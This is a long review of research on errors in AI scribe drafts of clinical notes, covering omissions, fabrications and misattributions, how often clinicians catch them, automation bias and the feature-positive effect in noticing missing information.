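| Kind of error | Candidates | Share accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 32.2% |
| Fabrication | 395 | 24.6% |
| Statement credited to the wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
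| Denial recorded as a report, or the reverse | 167 | 14.4% |
| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 10.7% |
| Patient's history recorded as an examination finding | 225 | 8.0% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

A reviewer with a transcript can settle most questions about a dose by checking the note against it. If the doctor said 5 mg and the note has 10 mg, the note is wrong. Reviewers can check for fabrications and wrong attributions in the same way, because the transcript usually shows whether anyone made the statement and who it was.

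Checking an omission takes an extra step. The reviewer can easily confirm that a fact is in the transcript and missing from the note, but must then decide whether the note needed it, and can't settle that from the transcript. With the missing ibuprofen in the invented telephone consultation, a sceptic could argue that the call was about amlodipine and that a short note need not list every painkiller.

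Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the reasons for rejecting 40 of the rejected omissions. In 17 cases the missing fact was not important enough, and in nine a note of that kind did not require it. In another ten the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, and in one it was never in the transcript. GPT-5.5 classified the other three as wrongly rejected, but the doctor on the team, who reviewed ten of the 40, agreed with the panel on all three. GPT-5.5 had also been one of the original reviewers, so this was not an independent audit.

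The ten facts that appeared elsewhere show how a technical rule can change the count. If a patient's penicillin allergy appears in the history but the allergy section is blank, the census would count the allergy as recorded. Some other audit schemes would count it as an omission, and a prescriber who checks only the allergy section would not see it.

The low acceptance rate strongly affected the census's mix of errors. The omission pass produced 78 accepted findings, and the twelfth, open-ended pass and the later sorting brought the total to 143. If the reviewers had accepted candidates from the omission pass as often as they accepted fabrication candidates, that pass alone would have produced about 316 accepted findings, more than any other class.

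The reviewers accepted 20.7% of candidate misattributions in which the note credited the wrong person or source, but only 8.0% of those in which it recorded the patient's account as an examination finding. This is possibly because a doctor can examine someone without describing it aloud, so reviewers cannot rule out an examination from the transcript of an office visit, though they can if the visit was a telephone call.

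Under the lenient instruction, the order of the categories changed little but the differences shrank. Acceptance ranged from 63% to 94%, compared with 3% to 31% under the strict instruction on the same sample. The main exception was text under the wrong heading, which rose from 4.3% to 88.5%. Such text is easy to defend as harmless, but almost any reviewer would want to move it.

These percentages measure how often an AI reviewer with the full transcript agreed that a proposed error was real, not how often a reader would catch one. A doctor reading a draft has to find the error first, often without a transcript, and Fox and colleagues did not test whether doctors could do this.

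### Clinicians disagree about what counts as an error

Human reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were real. Their agreement scored 0.24, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Bergman is affiliated with a scribe vendor, which has an interest in how strictly auditors count errors.

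In another study by Bergman's team, also cited by Fox and colleagues, unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a scribe's notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The percentages alone don't show whether the clinicians missed most of the errors or the automated reviewer flagged many passages that the clinicians had read and considered acceptable.

The same problem affects any attempt to measure catch rates from real notes. A doctor who leaves an error in the signed note may have skipped the passage, read it without noticing the mistake, or noticed the difference and decided that it did not matter. An auditor with a stricter standard would record all three as missed errors. This is most likely with omissions, because what counts as an omission depends on what the doctor thinks the note should contain. Some omissions that seem to get past reviewers may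 therefore be deliberate.

### How do scribes' notes compare with notes people write?

Error rates for AI scribes are hard to interpret without error rates for clinicians. In April 2026, researchers from the US Veterans Health Administration published a comparison of the two groups' notes in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) announced the result. According to the trade magazine RT, 11 scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, wrote notes from recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing their source.

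The human notes scored higher in all five cases. HealthDay reported that the gap was widest for a patient with acute low back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI scribes' notes averaged 20.3. The scribes' notes scored lower on all ten aspects of quality and trailed most on thoroughness, by 1.23 points on a five-point scale. That fits the audits in which omissions were the most common error, although the raters scored general quality and did not count errors.

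The recordings were a demanding test. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the five visits had speakers with accents, one had both voices muffled by masks, and one had background noise. The study also averaged results across 11 unnamed vendors. Anderson, who led the five-scribe audit, told The Hospitalist that quality was "quite variable across vendors", so a hospital with one of the better products might see a smaller gap.

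The scoring system also has weaknesses. It was a modified version of the PDQI-9, a questionnaire on which raters score how accurate, thorough or well organised a note is. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two sets of ratings for the same 220 emergency department notes were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. The Veterans study used six raters per note, which averages out some of this noise, and a gap of more than 23 points is too wide to put down to rater disagreement alone.

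A vendor's own study gave a more mixed result. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared notes from Suki, a commercial scribe, with notes that physicians wrote from the same 97 recordings of real visits. All the researchers had positions at Suki AI. Raters who had the recordings but did not know which notes were Suki's reported fabrications in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

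The physicians had the recording and the transcript, so 20% is surprisingly high. They may have written things that nobody said, or the raters may have counted ordinary clinical inferences as fabrications. The raters answered only yes or no, so a note with one trivial invention counted the same as a note with several dangerous ones. Palm and colleagues reported high agreement between raters on this question. But when the company later used the same questionnaire on 84 pairs of notes, Suki's *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* concluded that "no one could agree on what counts as a 'hallucination'".

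Unlike in the Veterans study, Suki's raters considered the AI notes more thorough than the physicians' notes. Palm and colleagues excluded recordings with very poor sound, which may explain part of the difference. They also had only one physician per specialty write the comparison notes, so one terse doctor could make the scribe look thorough across a whole specialty. Overall, the raters preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's note 39%, even though the AI notes contained more fabrications.

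Asgari and colleagues found the opposite pattern at Tortus, where notes that clinicians wrote from transcripts had slightly more fabrications than the AI notes but fewer omissions. They also cite an earlier study in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions each, so omissions made up about 80% of the total, much the same as in most audits of scribes. A high share of omissions may therefore be normal for any summary of a conversation, whether a person or an AI writes it.

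The writers in the Veterans, Suki and Tortus comparisons all worked from a recording or transcript of someone else's consultation. A doctor who writes up their own visit relies on memory and may leave out more, but also knows things a recording cannot capture, such as what the patient's ankles looked like. None of the three studies compared a scribe's draft with the note the treating doctor would otherwise have written.

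### How do scribe errors differ from dictation errors?

Raw dictation contains more errors than a scribe's draft, but they are mostly smaller. The 217 raw transcripts in Zhou's dictation study averaged about 38 errors each, compared with 2.9 per note in Biro's audit and 16.4 in Anderson's. But Zhou's team counted every wrong, missing or extra word, while the scribe auditors counted missing or incorrect information. One omission in a scribe's note can leave out several sentences of conversation.

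Omissions can also be harder to notice in an AI scribe's note than in dictated text. When dictation software drops a word, the rest of the sentence may show that something is missing. A scribe can leave out a whole subject, such as ibuprofen, so nothing in the note reminds a reader who has forgotten it.

Other errors rarely arise in dictation, because dictation software normally records only one speaker and does not select which statements to keep. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, lists several that doctors should look for, including words credited to the wrong speaker and content that the conversation does not support. A scribe may also keep a statement that the speaker later corrected. In one consultation in the census, a clinician named one device and immediately corrected it to another, but two of the three products recorded the first device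 as part of the care given.

Scribes also seem to produce less of the nonsense that Zhou's doctors were best at removing. None of the four main scribe audits has a category for nonsense. That doesn't prove scribes never produce it, but a language model that rewrites a garbled transcript will usually turn it into readable prose. About four-fifths of the transcript errors in Anderson's audit never affected the note. Readable prose can still be wrong, and the free scribe was especially prone to replacing a clinical term with an unrelated one that still made sense in context.

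## How many errors do clinicians catch when they review an AI draft?

To measure a catch rate, researchers need to know which errors a draft contains before a clinician reads it. In a planted-error study, they put the errors in themselves and count how many the reviewers correct. The planted-error study closest to scribe notes tested AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. It was published in 2025 by Joshua Biro's team at MedStar Health, the American hospital group that audited the 44 scribe drafts.

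### Four errors in 18 messages

Twenty primary care physicians each received 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the replies contained an error, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

- One misspelled the name of a medication.
- One gave out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to treat the signs of a possible blood clot as urgent.
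- One gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child whose symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency.

The first two are factual errors and the other two are harmful omissions. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to adequately address each error, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Only five caught the missed ketoacidosis. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty replies on average, and only one fixed all four. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

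Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty reply unchanged. For each reply, then, another four to eight edited it but left the error in place.

These physicians had an advantage over a doctor reviewing a scribe's note because they could compare the draft with the patient's message. But the message would not have shown them that the vaccination advice was out of date, and it did not mention diabetic ketoacidosis, so they had to make that diagnosis themselves. A scribe's omission, by contrast, leaves out something that came up in the consultation. The catch rate for scribe notes could therefore be higher, if remembering a conversation is easier than making a diagnosis, or lower, if the doctor has forgotten the conversation.

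### Twenty physicians are too few to rank the errors

Physicians caught each of the four errors between 25% (5 of 20) and 35% (7 of 20) of the time. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with the result, is 11% to 47% for the lowest rate and 18% to 57% for the highest, so the two ranges mostly overlap.

Comparing each physician's own results across the four replies could give a more sensitive test, since the same physicians reviewed them all, but it would not help much here. In the most favourable case, two physicians caught one error and missed the other, and nobody did the reverse. If the two errors were equally hard to catch, two physicians who each missed only one would miss the same one half the time, so this result would not show that one error was harder.

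Recruiting more physicians would narrow the intervals, but each error would still appear in only one reply. Some physicians may have recognised the misspelled drug and seen no harm in the typo, in which case their responses to it would be weak evidence of how often they miss a wrong dose. A study that ranks kinds of error needs several examples of each kind as well as more reviewers.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) nevertheless use the study as a human benchmark in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They observe that physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors, and suggest that people, unlike AI checkers, do not miss omissions selectively. They call the comparison only indicative, and the intervals are so wide that the true catch rates could differ greatly in either direction.

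### An invented splint in a discharge note

Reviewers in a Korean experiment did much better at catching one invented procedure. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency physicians write discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, the physicians repeated the cases in a different order, editing drafts a language model had written from the hospital record. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.

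The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one fabrication and six omissions, none of which they had planted. The fabrication recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. That is a detection rate of 83% (95% confidence interval 44% to 97%) for a single error. The physicians had also written up the same patient by hand earlier in the experiment, so they were more likely than most reviewers to know that there was no splint.

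Song and colleagues checked whether the physicians' handwritten notes included the items missing from the AI drafts. Of the 36 matching notes, 21 (58%) also left the item out. The researchers take this as a sign that the missing items mattered little. That may be true of some, but the other 15 notes did include the item, so some physicians thought it worth recording. The audit does not report how many physicians put the missing items back when they edited the drafts, so it has no catch rate for omissions to compare with the five out of six.

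The 58% figure also complicates any future measurement, because a physician who signs a note with a planted omission may think the missing item does not belong in it.

### Nobody seems to have planted errors in scribe notes

Fox and colleagues collected every published figure they could find on how well people detect omissions, and as of late August 2026 their list included no study that planted errors in scribe notes. Searches of PubMed and preprint archives found no such study either. *From authoring to editing*, a framework for training doctors to use AI scribes, argues that relying on a human reviewer makes sense only if the reviewer is competent at the task and actually does the review, and that the published evidence "speaks to neither".

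The available catch rates therefore come from other kinds of document. In a preliminary test in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians working without help found 50.4% of the omissions in AI-written medical summaries when they had the source document beside them. Fox and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues in which twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports.

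| Document | Errors | What reviewers could compare it with | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies to patients | Two factual errors and two harmful omissions | The patient's message | 25% to 35% for each error |
| Discharge notes | One fabricated procedure | The hospital record | 5 of 6 physicians |
| Medical summaries | Omissions | The source document | 50.4% |
| Radiology reports | Missing words | The rest of the report | 61.8% on average, from 42% to 92% |

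The table's rows differ in too many ways to show which kind of error is hardest to catch. A missing word, for example, is easier to notice than a missing subject. Reviewers who had the full source alongside the note caught 50.4% of omissions. Fox and colleagues regard that figure as optimistic because a doctor in clinic rarely reads a note that way.

In another test cited by Fox and colleagues, two physicians judged whether short clinical texts contained a wrong statement. One was right 81% of the time and the other 69%. These figures include correct verdicts on texts without errors, and a physician can flag a text without identifying what is wrong with it, so they don't measure the share of errors the physicians caught.

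### When doctors audit their own drafts

Most of the evidence about review of actual scribe notes comes from doctors rating their own drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who had volunteered to try a scribe. They produced 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. For each, the physician answered a short survey about four kinds of problem and rated how much harm any error could do.

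| Problem in the draft | Drafts affected |
| --- | --- |
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) |
| Fabrication | 41 (11.5%) |
| Real information wrongly included or misattributed | 33 (9.3%) |
| Bias that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) |

In one misattribution, the scribe recorded the spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. The survey had no separate category for numeric errors. It defined an omission as information the physician would have included if writing the note without AI, so each doctor judged omissions by their own note-writing habits.

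These percentages cover only the errors the physicians noticed. The physicians rated the drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the drafts were rated more than 21 hours after. A doctor who has forgotten that a patient mentioned losing weight cannot report that the draft left it out. The doctor then signs a note with that fact missing, and the audit records the draft as having no errors.

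A self-audit most undercounts the errors that are hardest to catch, so it can put the error types in the wrong order. If, hypothetically, physicians noticed half of the drafts with an omission and 90% of those with a fabrication, the true rates would be 36% for omissions and about 13% for fabrications. If they instead noticed 90% of the omissions and half of the fabrications, the true rates would be 20% and 23%, making fabrications more common. Taylor's data fit both possibilities.

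In their census, Fox and colleagues found omissions in a similar share of notes, but that does not confirm Taylor's figure, because both methods could miss many omissions and still produce similar totals.

Taylor's sample may also be unrepresentative, because the physicians were early adopters and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a report on another pilot, also took its safety data from doctors who audited a random selection of their own notes. An independent reviewer with the recording could find at least some of the errors the doctors missed.

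### Editing a draft is not the same as correcting it

Scribe vendors can automatically compare each draft with the signed note, so collecting editing data takes much less work than auditing notes. At Davis, the vendor supplied figures for 960 individual notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 of the notes (14.9%) unedited. The averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

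Some of the unedited notes may reflect careless review. But physicians reported no problems in 68% of the drafts they rated, so a careful reader could have approved many drafts unchanged. The physician who changed only 1.9% of words might be skimming, or might have a plain style that works well with the scribe.

Heavy editing is just as hard to interpret. The ear, nose and throat specialists at Davis reported no problems in any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. Most of those changes were presumably for style or added detail. The percentage of words changed can also give little weight to important corrections, since changing "50 mg" to "5 mg" alters only one word and rewriting a harmless sentence can alter twenty.

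In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, which used AI scribes from two vendors. Eight coders divided the changes into 713 edits. An edit could fall into several categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Subject of the edit | Share of edits |
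| --- | --- |
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Names, ages and other personal details | 8.8% |
| Plain words swapped for medical terms, or the reverse | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

Clinicians change the substance of AI drafts as well as the wording. In one example, they changed a dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from "one pump" to 500 mg. In other edits, they corrected the side of the body, changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit, and softened "due to" to "likely due to". They made 556 insertions of text and 393 deletions.

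Text that a clinician inserted could repair an omission, or it could add something from the patient's chart that nobody mentioned in the visit. Guo and colleagues had no recordings and did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct. In one note, the clinician changed a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin, to a suspected drug reaction after a negative blood test. The scribe's draft may have accurately recorded the clinician's first opinion.

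The study also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited and did not count the errors they left uncorrected. Medication appeared in 27.3% of the edits, but that could mean that clinicians check drugs carefully, that scribes make many mistakes with them, or that notes mention drugs often.

Self-reports from British GPs have the same limitation. Among 141 scribe users surveyed for *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes, while 41% said they corrected nearly all of their notes. Many of those corrections probably changed things the GPs would not call errors. Another 16% said they corrected 10% of their notes or fewer, but the survey does not show whether these GPs had better drafts or read them less closely.

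In the Korean experiment, editing may have made the notes slightly worse in some ways. Three other emergency physicians scored the drafts and the edited versions out of 5 without knowing which was which. Editing raised the average score for conciseness from 3.98 to 4.23, but lowered completeness from 4.34 to 4.23 and correctness from 4.45 to 4.38. Both drops were small and were no longer statistically significant when Song and colleagues used only the first 50 cases each rater scored. Still, physicians who shorten a note can remove correct information, and a measure of words changed would count that deletion the same way as a correction.

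### Automation bias

One possible reason reviewers leave errors in place is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest measurement of this bias.

Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on a standard scale of suspicion. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

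| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these cases right. The drop may be a different size in ordinary practice, because the system was simulated, no patient's care depended on the answers, and 30% of the suggestions in the main test were wrong. AI can also be useful overall even if clinicians are susceptible to its bad advice. Sánchez also reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, in which screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading.

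In another experiment, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and had an unusually high number of AI errors, but a missing prompt resembles an omission in a note because, in both cases, nothing alerts the reader to the problem.

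There is good reason to doubt that these results carry over to clinical notes. A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow may reasonably give weight to a second opinion, but a doctor checking a scribe's note was in the room and so should have less need to defer. A doctor who clearly remembers hearing "150 over 85" can tell that a draft with "115/85" is wrong. That advantage shrinks as memory fades. The literature includes anecdotes of clinicians who did not recognise their own AI-written notes, according to Medical Economics.

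Evidence from written advice also supports the effect. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For one group, the model's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in AI, so training did not prevent the problem, but the trial cannot show whether it helped because there was no untrained group. The physicians were also making diagnoses rather than checking a record of something they had witnessed.

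The Korean physicians worked with text much closer to a clinical note. For five of the six, the edited notes shared more wording with the AI draft than with the notes they had written by hand for the same patients. The draft evidently influenced what they recorded, though not necessarily for the worse, because raters considered the drafts more complete and correct than the handwritten notes.

Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, list automation bias as one of several possible explanations for the misses in their patient-message study. They also suggest that once a draft proposes a likely diagnosis, such as a stomach virus, readers find it harder to think of a less likely one. The study could not separate these explanations. It also had no comparison group writing replies without AI drafts, and some of the physicians who missed the ketoacidosis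 might have missed it anyway.

Clinicians may show the same bias toward human work. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. That fits the dictation study by Zhou and colleagues, where doctors left in most of the errors that remained after a human transcriptionist had edited the text.

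### When errors are rare

Psychologists have found that people doing a visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They call this the low-prevalence effect. It can occur without AI, possibly because people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner.

Wachter's worry about reading the fiftieth draft after 49 perfect ones applies the same idea to scribes. Biro's team similarly suggested that physicians reviewing the patient messages may have become less vigilant over the session because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. The team tested only one error rate, so they could not show that physicians would have caught more errors if more of the drafts had been faulty.

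Reading a note differs from searching an image in ways that could weaken the effect. A luggage screener knows roughly what a weapon looks like and has no other reason to study the suitcase, whereas a wrong fact in a note has no characteristic appearance, and the doctor may be reading for other purposes, such as deciding what to do next. Errors in scribe drafts are also not especially rare. Physicians in Taylor's study reported some problem in about a third of the drafts they rated, though they considered an error potentially serious in only 5.3%. Regular small mistakes might keep a reviewer alert, but they might also teach the reviewer to expect only small ones.

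Researchers could test whether the low-prevalence effect applies to notes by giving similar reviewers the same planted errors among different numbers of clean drafts. If it does, existing experiments probably overstate catch rates for serious errors, because 22% of the patient messages contained a planted error and serious errors in scribe drafts seem to be much rarer.

More accurate scribes would also reduce errors in signed notes by less than they reduce errors in drafts. Suppose a batch of drafts contains 100 errors and reviewers catch 60% of them, leaving 40. A better scribe makes only 50 errors, but reviewers become less attentive and catch 40% of them, leaving 30. Halving the errors in the drafts has cut the errors in the signed notes by only a quarter.

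## Do reviewers notice what is missing?

Omissions may be the hardest errors to catch. Biro gave the usual reason in the audit of 44 scribe drafts, which is that a clinician can recognise wrong text on the page but has to remember the visit to notice a missing fact. Remembering gets harder if the clinician has seen several other patients before reviewing the note.

In the invented telephone consultation, the draft gives the blood pressure as "115/85". A doctor who has half forgotten the call may still think that looks low for this patient. The draft does not mention ibuprofen, so she has to remember unprompted that he takes it.

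Checking for omissions also takes more work than checking for wrong text, because the doctor has to go through the whole consultation, not just the statements in the draft. When Fox and colleagues listed the core facts of each consultation for a set of test notes, the lists averaged 25 to 33 facts, depending on where the consultations came from. A doctor who reviews the day's notes in the evening would have to recall about that many facts for every patient.

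Biro suggested this explanation but did not test it. O'Kane and colleagues make the same point, but their review doesn't give separate catch rates for omissions and wrong text. The residents in Biro's audit, who had just read the scripts aloud, reported 88 omissions and 39 errors of all other kinds, so people can notice missing facts when their memory is fresh.

### Experiments on noticing what is absent

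People and animals learn more easily from something that is present than from something that is absent. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect, and Jenkins and Sainsbury first observed it in pigeons in 1969. *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (Rassin, 2023) describes the experiment by Newman and colleagues (1980) that firmly established it in humans. Participants saw cards with four symbols each, guessed whether each card was "good", and then learned whether they were right. They needed 17.8 trials on average to work out the rule when the presence of a particular symbol made a card good, and 62.9 when its absence did.

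Other experiments found a smaller gap. Richardson and Massel (1982) gave participants both kinds of problem, and the participants needed 39 trials when the answer was something present and 59 when it was something absent. Rassin gave 82 students five puzzles of each kind, and they solved an average of 2.93 presence puzzles and 2.52 absence puzzles. Two-fifths of the students did better on the presence puzzles, but a fifth did better on the absence puzzles.

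One proposed explanation, the same as Biro's, is that people have to recall what is absent but only recognize what is present. Rassin points out that nobody has tested the explanations, so the effect cannot confirm that omissions are hard to catch because they require recall. The card task also differs from reviewing a note. Participants saw cards with and without the crucial symbol, whereas a doctor never sees a complete version of the draft. However, the doctor took part in the consultation and does not have to discover a hidden rule.

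An experiment on omission neglect, the tendency to overlook missing information when making a judgement, is closer to reviewing a note. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used diagrams that listed the reasons a car might fail to start. One group of mechanics saw the full diagram and estimated how many of 100 failures each cause would explain. Another group, whose diagram omitted three of the main causes, should have assigned all the failures from those causes to "all other problems", but they assigned too few. Both students and experienced garage mechanics were quite insensitive to the omissions.

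Like a doctor reviewing a draft, the mechanics were experts looking at a plausible but incomplete account. They could have seen the gap from general knowledge of cars, without remembering a particular event, so people can overlook omissions even when they have not forgotten anything.

People are also less confident when they report that something is absent. In a simple visual test in *Stage 2 Registered Report: Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception*, participants reported whether a pattern was there, and their confidence was 20% lower on average when they answered that it was not. Low confidence might matter in medical review if it leads a doctor who suspects a gap in the record to decide that the subject never came up.

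Warning reviewers that something may be missing may help them notice it. Rassin (2014), in *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence*, found that telling participants the answer might lie in something absent reduced the effect. The physicians who rated their own drafts for Taylor and colleagues were similarly prompted by a survey question about omissions, and they reported omissions more often than any other problem. The study had no comparison group without the form, so the prompt may have helped, or omissions may simply have been the most common problem.

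### Missing advice and missing facts

In the patient-message study, physicians caught the two omissions about as often as the two factual errors, which seems to contradict Biro's argument. But with 20 physicians and four errors, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Physicians also didn't have to rely on memory to catch these omissions. For example, one reply failed to treat the signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The patient's symptoms were on the screen, so a physician needed only medical knowledge to notice what was missing.

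Medical knowledge helps a doctor much less when the record omits a fact about a particular patient, such as that he takes ibuprofen for his knee. Knowing that ibuprofen can cause swelling might prompt her to wonder whether she asked him about it, but she would still need another source for the answer. The patient-message study did not test omissions like this, so its result is compatible with Biro's argument but does not support it.

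Memory cannot be the only obstacle, though. In a test by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians had the source document beside the summary and still found only about half of the omissions. They did, however, have to check the source fact by fact. Without a detection rate for incorrect text, we cannot tell from this result whether omissions were harder to find than incorrect statements.

Reviewers are probably more likely to notice an omission when something other than memory points to it. The table gives examples, the last three from the scribe census by Fox and colleagues.

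| Missing from the text | Possible clue | Where the reviewer can find the missing content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent advice about a possible blood clot | The symptoms in the patient's message | Medical knowledge |
| The patient's answer about allergies | A prescription with no allergy status, or an empty allergy field | Memory, the recording, the patient's record or the patient |
| The working diagnosis | Treatment advice with no diagnosis | Memory or the recording |
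| Advice to stay off work | Usually none | Memory, the recording or the patient |

Problems with allergies and medication lists were the largest group of errors in the census, with 111 findings representing about 47 distinct errors. All three scribes made them, and some involved wrong or invented text. In one omission, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription without any allergy status. A doctor who expects to see allergies wherever there is a prescription could notice the gap, but would not know from the note whether the patient had said "none" or "penicillin".

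One scribe made all of the dropped-diagnosis errors, about 32 distinct ones across 22 consultations. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included the resulting advice without the diagnosis. The scribe left out diagnoses in both note formats the researchers tried, so the cause was probably the product's design rather than a few misheard conversations.

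The doctor who made a diagnosis may have trouble noticing that it is missing from the note, even though most doctors expect a note to contain one. To a doctor who already knows that the patient has gastroenteritis, the advice makes sense without the diagnosis. A colleague who reads the note a month later has to guess what the advice was for. Fox and colleagues recommend that doctors check directly whether the note contains the diagnosis they gave the patient.

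In another consultation, the clinician told the patient not to go to work until the problem was sorted out, but the plan didn't mention this. A treatment plan without advice about work looks normal, so a reviewer would probably notice the gap only if they remembered giving the advice. The census had 16 findings about missing work advice or sick notes, but the AI reviewers rated only three of them highly important. Nobody knows how many of these omissions would have reached a signed note.

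### When a template exposes the gap

A template with a fixed field for each item can make an omission visible. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) used such a template for medication histories in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*. Ten pharmacists recorded simulated interviews through smart glasses, and an AI scribe filled in fields such as the patient's allergies and each drug's name, strength and dose. The researchers counted an omission when the scribe marked an item as missing although it was in the recording.

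The researchers checked 2,160 items from 100 interviews. With audio alone, the scribe made 358 omissions and recorded the strength and form correctly for 28% of the medicines, because these details were often visible on the packet but not said aloud. With both audio and video, it made 10 omissions. The researchers could fill in all 10 from the transcript and still images that came with the report, and the markers showed them where to look.

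The template did not help when the scribe filled a field with the wrong answer. One patient was allergic to prawns, but the scribe recorded the allergies as "nil known". Menz and colleagues classed this as a commission error because the field contained wrong text. The allergy is missing from the record, as it would be after an omission, but a reader sees a completed field and has less reason to check it.

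Templates also cover only what their designers expected. An empty allergy field can show that the allergy status is missing, but a template may have no field for advice about work. If the scribe never recognised ibuprofen as one of the patient's medicines, the medication list has no empty row to show the omission. And if doctors routinely leave many fields blank, reviewers may not notice one more.

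Doctors can also create their own reminders. Several GPs interviewed for *Ambient scribe in general practice* said that essential information or risk factors were occasionally missing from the AI's summaries. One kept making personal notes because he could not rely on the system. With even a few handwritten words, a doctor can check the draft against them instead of relying on memory, though writing them takes some of the time the scribe was meant to save.

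### When the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note

Clinical notes often state the same fact more than once, as Fox and colleagues found when they tried to make test notes by deleting one fact from each. Of 1,791 facts in the original notes, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place. Among the critical details that a scribe could plausibly get wrong, 52% did. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the researchers' checks. The others failed mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the edited note no longer read naturally.

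In one test note, the researchers deleted an important finding from the examination section but left a mention of it in the doctor's overall impression. The examination section still read normally. A doctor who remembered the finding and looked for it would see it in the impression and might stop there. Remembering the finding, which should help the doctor notice the omission, would instead reassure them that the note was complete.

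A careful reader could still notice that the impression relies on a finding the examination section does not contain. The automated checkers in the study missed it, but the researchers did not test whether doctors would. This kind of omission is often less harmful because the fact is still in the note. The risk is that a later reader will look only at the section where the fact should be and miss it.

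### When leaving something out is good practice

A note, unlike a transcript, leaves out part of the consultation. O'Kane and colleagues point out that deciding what a note can safely omit takes judgement, and that capturing more does not necessarily produce a better record.

Clinicians leave out a great deal when they write notes themselves. Fox and colleagues compared 53 clinician-written notes from recorded British consultations with their transcripts and found 1,030 discrepancies, of which 574 were missing facts, or about 11 per note. Some of these omissions were probably sensible, but the researchers graded a third of all the discrepancies as critical. In a study of nurses cited by O'Kane and colleagues, half of the patient problems raised in conversation were missing from the written record.

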